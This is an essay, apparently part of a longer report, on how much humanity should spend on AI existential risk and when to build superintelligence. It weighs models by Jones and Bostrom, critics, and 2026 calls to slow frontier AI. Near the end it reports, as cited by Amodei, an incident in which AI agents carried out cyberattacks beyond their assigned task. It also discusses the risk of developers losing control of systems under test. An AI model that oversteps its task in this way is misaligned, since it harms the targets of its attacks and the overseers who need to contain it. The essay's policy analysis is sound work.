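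In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) reaches much larger sums for AI alone. He starts from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP in reduced economic activity to limit it. Many experts think that AI is at least as dangerous over the next decade. Jones says the 4% suggests how much people will sacrifice to avoid a risk of that size, though he does not claim it was the right amount for Covid.

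In his model, a person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk from AI. After a period of about ten years, extinction either happens or does not, and the person enjoys the rest of life only if it does not. The best division satisfies

**share spent on safety ÷ share consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life**

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of remaining life is measured in years of consumption and is about 180 at $10 million per life. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so people should spend a little under 2% of GDP.

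Jones then makes effectiveness depend on how much people spend. In his baseline, half of the risk remains however much people spend, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the rest. Without counting future generations, the best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

Since nobody knows the true inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times with different values, including risks from zero to 2%. In 65% of the runs the best policy is to spend at least 1% of GDP a year, and in 33% it is to spend nothing. Spending nothing is best when the risk is very low or money does little to reduce it. Jones repeats the 1% claim in the abstract of the published chapter. For the United States, 1% of GDP is about $280 billion a year, compared with the $1 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley set aside for AI.

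The baseline result fails a simple check. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs about 1.6 years' income and lowers the chance of dying by a third of a percentage point. Jones values the life that remains after the ten years at about 120 years' income, so the reduction in risk is worth 0.4 years' income, a quarter of its cost. The equations in his March 2025 version seem to compare the benefit with one year of spending instead of ten.

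The table shows how much this matters. Jones's own results are the 15.8% and 29.5% in the third column. The other figures come from putting different inputs into his equations or counting the cost of all ten years.

| Risk of extinction over ten years | Whose lives count | Best share of GDP, Jones's equations | Best share, counting all ten years of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | People now alive | 15.8% | 0% |
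| 1% | Also one future generation | 29.5% | about 5% |
| 1% | Also a hundred trillion future people | about 93% | about 84% |
| 10% | People now alive | about 40% | 15.8% |

At a 1% risk, the corrected baseline supports no spending unless future people count, but counting just one future generation is enough to justify some. At a 10% risk, people alive today have enough reason to spend nearly a sixth of their income. The median answer in the AI Impacts survey was also 10%, but for a broader outcome and with no ten-year limit.

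The third row shows the same overshoot that worries Shulman and Thornley. Spending 30% of GDP would lower a 1% risk to 0.56%. Raising spending to 84% would lower it only to 0.50%, since money cannot remove the remaining risk.

All these figures also assume that safety spending is very inefficient. In Jones's baseline, $1 billion removes about 0.001% of the risk, whereas Greaves and MacAskill suppose that it removes 1%. Suppose they are right about the first billion, and each later billion removes the same fraction of the remaining risk that money can remove. Then, even if the risk is 1% and only present people count, the best policy is to spend about 0.1% of GDP, or $30 billion a year. Jones's figure of 1% of GDP would be too much, because a tenth of that would remove nearly all the risk that money can remove.

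So the case based on present people depends mostly on how effective the spending is, which nobody has measured. Jones says he can't give the exact right amount to spend (Gilson 2026, an article for Stanford's business school). The case for spending much more than governments do now is considerably stronger than the case for spending any particular share of GDP.

Another weakness is how Jones uses the value of a statistical life. Economists derive this value from small risks, often around 1 in 10,000, but Jones applies it to risks a hundred times larger. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, which is more than the average American produces in a year. People may be unable or unwilling to pay proportionally more to avoid larger risks.

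A high risk of extinction may make present people less willing to pay to prevent it. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) models parents who care about their descendants. Money they save for their children still does some good if the parents die early, but not if extinction kills the children too. The more likely extinction is, the less reason people have to invest in anything long-term, including preventing extinction. This may help to explain why societies spend so little on the problem, and is a reason not to rely on each generation's willingness to invest for the long term.

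### The reasons advocates and funders give

The best-known public statement on AI risk does not mention future generations. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a single sentence, signed by leading AI scientists and company heads, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Governments already try to prevent pandemics and nuclear wars for the sake of people now alive, so someone could sign the statement without any view about N. But the statement gives no reasons, and some signatories may have been thinking of 10^24 future lives.

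Future people matter more to the case made by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. Its guide *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* describes how the group's focus moved from global poverty to factory farming and then to future generations. If each generation lasts a century and humanity survives for 100 million years, a million generations are still to come. The guide then uses a version of Parfit's comparison between two nuclear wars to explain why existential risks deserve special attention.

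In 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to put its proactive effort into AI. *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) gives reasons that are mostly about timing. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks, could plausibly arrive within a decade. There is a chance to influence it before laws and norms settle, and few people work on the risks. Until January 2026 the page referred to AGI by 2030, but 80,000 Hours now thinks 2030–2035 is more likely.

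The number of future people cannot explain this change, because 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as its top problem since 2016 and its view of that number was much the same in both years. But the number still helps to explain why AI was at the top. The group's stated aim is to do the most good over the long term, and its readers could give to global health charities instead. According to the guide, some of these charities can save a child's life for $3,000. If only present people counted, AI safety would have to save lives for less than that, which it does at a 10% risk but not on Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures.

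Open Philanthropy, the foundation whose AI spending Greaves and MacAskill discuss, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Holden Karnofsky, who led it for many years, favoured "worldview diversification", which means dividing money among several moral outlooks instead of giving it all to the one with the highest expected value. Under this policy, the number of future people, N, can determine how a longtermist share of the budget is spent, but even a very large N is no reason to take money from the share set aside for global health.

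### Whether large numbers excuse harm

The philosopher Émile Torres argues that astronomical numbers of future people are dangerous because they make any present suffering look trivial. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru also argue that visions of a vast future help AI companies justify their race for AGI, while the harms fall on people with little power. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* similarly criticises wealthy groups in the global North for worrying about future suffering "while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". It cites disinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate today's language models.

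The formula can justify harm. If there would be a hundred trillion future lives, a project that killed a million people but lowered the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 100 million lives in expectation.

Many longtermists reply that people have rights which forbid killing a million of them for the sake of a better total. This works if the right is absolute. But many people who believe in rights think rights give way when enough is at stake, and if the threshold is a fixed number of expected lives, a large enough future population will always pass it. With 10^24 future lives, lowering the risk by one in a billion billion saves a million lives in expectation. To deny that such expected gains can override the right, one must hold that either tiny probabilities or people who might never exist don't count towards the threshold.

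Rights are even less help against the charge of neglect. If a donor gives $1 billion to AI safety instead of bednets, 250,000 people die whom bednets would have saved. Critics object to this, but on most accounts of rights the donor wrongs nobody, because no particular person had a claim to the donation.

A better answer is to show that the spending also benefits people alive today. If saving a life costs $120, the earlier estimate for a 10% risk, a critic who cares only about present people should support the spending. The critic's complaint is stronger if the cost is $12,000 per life, because the donor then has to count the benefits to future people to justify the choice.

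### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics also say that concern about existential risk draws attention away from biased algorithms, deepfakes and lost jobs. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". A British House of Lords committee warned that exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate dangers.

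*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out the argument that talk of extinction distracts from current harms, and questions each step. One premise is that such talk increases hype and investment, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT increased both investment and worry. Even if the talk did attract investment, it would not follow that people paid less attention to current harms. The paper accepts, however, that technology executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could cause such a distraction.

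Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group that saw none. They all then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

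Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants in every group rated as more likely than existential ones. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance.

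This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about present harms. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of such coverage, and the headlines were about catastrophe, not the number of people who might live if humanity avoids one. The experiments also do not show what happens inside institutions, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Even if readers can worry about extinction without worrying less about deepfakes, a regulator with twenty staff has to decide what they will work on.

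## Whether to build advanced AI sooner or later

Slower AI development may leave more time for safety work, but it also postpones AI's benefits. People it might have cured will die in the meantime, and energy from stars that could have supported billions of lives will go unused. How long a delay is worth accepting depends heavily on whose lives count.

### Delay when every possible life counts

In 2003, Bostrom estimated that each century of delay in settling the local supercluster would forgo up to 10^38 potential lives, or about 10^29 per second. If only biological people count, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives per second. This seems to be a reason to hurry, since an invention that brought settlement forward by one second would appear to do more good than almost any charity.

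He drew the opposite conclusion, because galaxies last for billions of years. If their resources stay usable for T years and delay wastes them at an even rate, each year of delay costs 1/T of the future's value. Lowering the chance of an existential catastrophe by Δp gains a share Δp of that value, so it is worth a delay of up to

**Δp × T years**

If the future lasts one billion years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. Bostrom puts the figure at over ten million. The number of lives around each star doesn't affect the result, because doubling it doubles both the loss from delay and the loss from extinction.

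Waiting also puts some galaxies permanently out of reach. Ord puts the farthest distance anyone can reach at 16.5 billion light years, and this limit shrinks by about one light year for each year of waiting. The reachable volume is proportional to the cube of that distance, so it falls by 3 parts in 16.5 billion a year, or about one part in 5.5 billion. By this measure, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by just 2 × 10^-10.

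Both calculations assume that humanity is safe while it waits. Ord puts the total existential risk at 1 in 6 and the risk from AI at 1 in 10, which leaves about 7% per century, or 0.07% a year, for other dangers. If aligned AI would end those dangers, delaying it by a year loses 0.07% of the future's expected value. Reducing AI risk by one percentage point would then justify a delay of about 14 years rather than ten million.

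### Bostrom's model for people alive today

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers the same choice but counts only people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and without radical advances in medicine nearly everyone now alive will be dead within a century.

His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

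**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%**

At a 97% risk of dying from superintelligence, the average person can expect 42 more years if it is built, compared with 40 if it is not. If superintelligence would raise those 40 years only to 60, the highest risk at which the average person still gains falls to 33%. If those 60 years would also be twice as good as life today, that limit rises to 67%.

Bostrom then lets people wait while safety work lowers the risk. In this model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

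**(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)**

where m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%), m₁ is the rate with it (1/1,400, or 0.07%), and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, people should launch when it reaches 19%.

Someone who counts all future people can use nearly the same formula. Bostrom mentions a 2021 model by Binder that weighs the risk of launching against the risk that something else destroys humanity first. With constant rates, the best launch point is λ ÷ (λ + r), where λ is now the yearly chance of human extinction from other causes instead of the rate at which individuals die. The table uses a λ of 0.07% and gives the delay for starting risks of 10% and 50%.

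| Yearly fall in AI risk | Existing people: launch at or below | Delay from 10% / 50% | All future people: launch at or below | Delay from 10% / 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none / none | 6.5% | 43 / 203 years |
| 5% | 32% | none / 9 years | 1.3% | 39 / 70 years |
| 10% | 19% | none / 9 years | 0.7% | 26 / 41 years |
| 50% | 3% | 1.6 / 4 years | 0.1% | 7 / 9 years |

If only existing people count, a 10% risk from advanced AI, the median in the AI Impacts survey, does not justify any delay unless safety work removes about a fifth of the remaining risk each year. Very slow safety progress also favours an early launch on this view, because people would keep dying during the wait while the risk barely fell. If all future people count, it is better to wait for decades in most of these cases.

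### Discounting, quality of life and the worst off

Pure time preference gives less weight to the distant centuries of a long life but barely reduces the weight of dying soon. A discount rate of 3% a year lowers the highest acceptable risk in Bostrom's simplest model from 97% to 44%. In the timing model, if safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, discounting lowers the risk level at which it is best to launch from 19% to 15%.

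Better lives after the launch have the opposite effect. If they are twice as good as lives today, the launch point rises to 25% at the same discount rate. It can never exceed 34%, however good life becomes, because people must survive the launch to enjoy it. In this case, discounting favours an earlier launch, because impatient people dislike waiting for a large improvement.

Extra years may also be worth less to someone who already has many. Bostrom points out that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die immediately. He models this with a measure of risk aversion from health economics, which lowers the limit in the simplest model only from 97% to about 93%.

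Even among existing people, the best launch date differs from person to person. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula without discounting implies that someone with five years left to live does best if AI is launched once the risk has fallen to 65%, while someone with 60 years left does best if the launch waits until it has fallen to 13%. People who are sick or poor also have less to lose and more to gain from a launch, so Bostrom thinks giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier date.

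One could instead think that a life is complete at about 70 and further years add little, which would favour a much later launch. Bostrom rejects this view, partly because of a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds of them were willing to give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but not much evidence about whether a 900th year is worth as much as a 50th.

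### Fast development followed by a brief pause

Bostrom does not recommend launching AGI as soon as it becomes possible. Until AGI exists, safety researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which methods will still work. Once it exists, they can examine how it behaves and use its abilities in their research. He expects safety research to then advance very rapidly for a few weeks or months and fairly fast for about a year, before slowing as researchers run out of easier problems.

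On these assumptions, the best pause after AGI becomes possible often lasts between a few months and a few years, and it can be worth hurrying to reach that point. Bostrom summarises this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario where AGI is five years away by default, the best plan for some parameter settings brings the launch forward by 3.7 years.

He also models safety tests that more dangerous systems are more likely to fail. With such tests, people do better by basing the launch date on the results than by fixing it in advance. They launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. The tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

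The burst of rapid safety progress is an assumption, and nobody has measured it. The plan also requires developers to keep a very capable system under control while they study it, and to stop just when launching first would be most profitable. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use up its lead taking extra precautions, but he notes that current leads last only a few months. That would be long enough for only the shorter pauses his model recommends.

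A government ban or an international agreement could last longer, but he lists many ways it could do harm. Development might move into military programmes or to less cautious countries. Computers would probably keep improving during the pause, so AI might advance dangerously fast afterwards. A temporary ban could also become permanent, for example if the people in charge are always healthy enough to prefer waiting.

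### What a one-year delay must achieve

About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.75% of the 8.2 billion alive. If all of them would otherwise have lived to benefit from superintelligence, a one-year delay helps existing people only if it lowers the risk from AI by at least about 0.75 percentage points.

The table extends this calculation to larger populations. In the first three rows, the loss from delay is the 62 million people who die before they can benefit, as a share of everyone who counts. In the last row, it is the share of galaxies that move out of reach. The right-hand column adds 0.07 points for the yearly risk from other dangers, assuming that aligned AI would end them.

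| Lives counted | Cut in AI risk needed | If aligned AI would also end other dangers |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 0.75 points | 0.8 points |
| Also 30 billion future births (lasting low fertility) | 0.16 points | 0.2 points |
| Also a hundred trillion future lives on Earth | 0.00006 points | 0.07 points |
| Everyone who could live in the reachable universe | 0.00000002 points | 0.07 points |

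In the middle column, the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 40 million. In the right-hand column they differ by a factor of only about 12, and a galactic future justifies no more delay than a future on Earth. Low fertility also narrows the difference. In the middle column, someone who expects only 30 billion more births needs a cut about a fifth as large as someone who counts only the living does.

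These figures are based on the assumptions that aligned AI is equally valuable to everyone who lives to see it and that delay does not change how many people are born later. They slightly overstate the cut in risk needed to justify delay, because some of the people who die while waiting would have died in a failed launch anyway.

The comparison also shows that Bostrom's timing model uses too high a death rate. Its annual rate of 2.5% is more than three times the actual 0.75%, because the model spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people now alive will die decades from now. At the actual rate, with safety work removing a tenth of the risk each year, existing people should wait until the risk falls to about 6%, not 19%. If the risk starts at 10%, that means a delay of almost five years instead of none. The death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, so the error matters most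 for short delays, which are the ones Bostrom usually recommends.

### Objections to the model

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the conclusions of Bostrom's paper reckless. He finds it odd that Bostrom, whose earlier work helped found longtermism, now leaves out future generations. He also thinks Bostrom can use the paper's narrow scope to disown the policies the paper seems to support. Bostrom does say that his models do not by themselves imply any policy, and he leaves to later work an analysis that counts future people.

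Häggström's stronger objection is that the models count only the wellbeing of people alive today, many of whom also want humanity to continue. Bostrom thinks people's concern for their relatives roughly cancels out, since the old care about the young and the young care about the old, but a wish for humanity to survive does not cancel out in this way.

One can add this wish to the simplest model. Suppose that each person values humanity's survival as much as h extra years of their own life, and that humanity would survive without superintelligence. The highest acceptable risk is then

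**1,360 ÷ (1,400 + h)**

If h is 40 years, so that people care about humanity's survival as much as about the rest of their own lives, the limit falls only from 97% to 94%. To lower it to 12%, h would have to be 10,000 years. But if superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, an h of 40 years lowers the limit from 33% to 20%. Concern for humanity's survival therefore matters much more if 1,400-year lives are doubtful.

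There are good reasons to doubt that promise. A superintelligence could be safe and still fail to stop ageing, or its treatments could take decades to reach most people. If people have a 10% chance of getting the 1,400 years and otherwise get only the usual 40, the limit falls to 77%. If the chance is 1%, the limit falls to 25%.

Medicine might also slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom considers a case in which people become confident that age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. Existing people would then lose no more by waiting 50 years for safer AI than they would now lose by waiting less than ten. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if AGI is still several decades away.

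Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. He suspects that most people would not accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. That is a guess, but the comparison with surgery supports his demand for consent, since a patient may refuse an operation even if it would raise their life expectancy.

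Another objection is that, in the models, a 97% chance that everyone dies is no worse than certain death for 97% of people. Bostrom notes that one can read the risk as the expected share of the population that dies. Under his simplest model, it would therefore also be worth killing about eight billion people so that the other 250 million could live for another 1,400 years on average. Almost everyone would find this monstrous. Yet people who want humanity to continue should think a 97% chance of extinction is even worse, because the 250 million survivors could have descendants.

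The same problem arises at lower risks. If safety work removes 5% of the risk each year, the best choice under the timing model is to launch at a 32% risk of killing everyone, which the model treats as equivalent to killing 2.6 billion people. Deliberate killing may be worse than taking a risk, and it leaves a more unequal result, but developers who knowingly launched at that risk would also be seriously to blame.

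### How much risk economic growth is worth

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk people should accept for higher incomes and longer lives. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of extinction. It is worth using AI for another year as long as

**value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption < growth rate ÷ yearly risk**

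The right-hand side is 10. For an average American the left-hand side is about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000. The left-hand side rises as people get richer, since they have more to lose and each further gain in consumption matters less to them.

The best policy depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If AI carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, people should use AI for 40 years. Their consumption would grow 55-fold, and they would accept a one in three chance of extinction. But many economists assume that wellbeing approaches a ceiling. In one such case, even infinite consumption would make a year of life only about a sixth better than it is now. People should then stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If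 the yearly risk is 2%, they should not use AI at all in either case.

In Jones's second model, people face the whole risk once, when they adopt the technology. The table gives the highest risk they should accept. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for an average of 100 years. Halving the death rate would raise that average to 200.

| How extra consumption affects wellbeing | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Immediate infinite consumption |
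|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling adds about the same | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| Wellbeing approaches a ceiling | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| Wellbeing approaches a ceiling faster | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

If wellbeing has a ceiling, halving the death rate justifies far more extinction risk than unlimited wealth does. Extra years of life can make up for the years people might lose to extinction, but more money adds little to the wellbeing of someone who is already rich.

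In this model, giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on how AI affects the death rate. In the middle row, with infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does nothing to reduce the death rate, but rises from 30% to 91% if AI halves it. Lower death rates make later populations larger, and those extra people count for more when the future gets more weight. In a simpler example without discounting, Jones shows that doubling life expectancy also doubles the population, which would justify a risk of up to 50%.

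This seems to contradict Bostrom's 2003 argument because the two consider different choices. In Jones's model, people must adopt AI now or never. If they could get the same medical advances later at a lower risk, giving more weight to the future would usually favour waiting. Jones agrees that delay may be best while safety work can still reduce the risk. He adds that many people consider a 10% chance of extinction worse than the death of 10% of the population, which could lower the risk they should accept.

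### The calls for a slower pace in 2026

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes its warning that AI could soon advance faster than people can understand or control it. The signatories want industry, governments and society to have the option of buying time, and they ask the United States government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that would require.

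The letter's signatories want to make a delay possible because no company can realistically slow down alone, a problem that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares to a prisoner's dilemma. The letter does not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, and Fortune (2026) describes its wording as careful and slightly vague. Anyone who fears losing control of AI within their own lifetime could sign such a letter without any view about N.

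In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which calls on companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Amodei also considers how delay would harm people now alive. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5–10 years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Amodei wants to slow AI development, not halt it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers use the time to improve alignment. At the current death rate, a two-year delay is as bad for existing people as adding about 1.5 percentage points of risk. If the risk is 10% and the delay halves it, the 5-point reduction clearly makes the delay worthwhile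 for them. If the risk is only 1%, the delay is not worthwhile for them even if it removes all of the risk. Someone who counts a hundred trillion future lives should still accept the delay, even if aligned AI would end all other dangers.

Amodei wants the extra time before AI reaches critical capabilities, whereas Bostrom would take most of it afterwards. One of Amodei's reasons is that safety researchers can already learn a great deal from today's models. He also cites an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which AI agents carried out cyberattacks that went beyond their assigned task. If developers cannot reliably contain the systems they are testing, it is dangerous to wait until they have built a much more capable system before pausing.

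In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei says he thinks the risk from building AI depends on how carefully developers train and test their systems, and on whether they hold a system back when something looks wrong. He rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, a year's delay does little good unless developers use it for this safety work. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz agrees that carelessness can make the risks much worse, but objects that Amodei gives little argument for his claim that good practice can make them very small.
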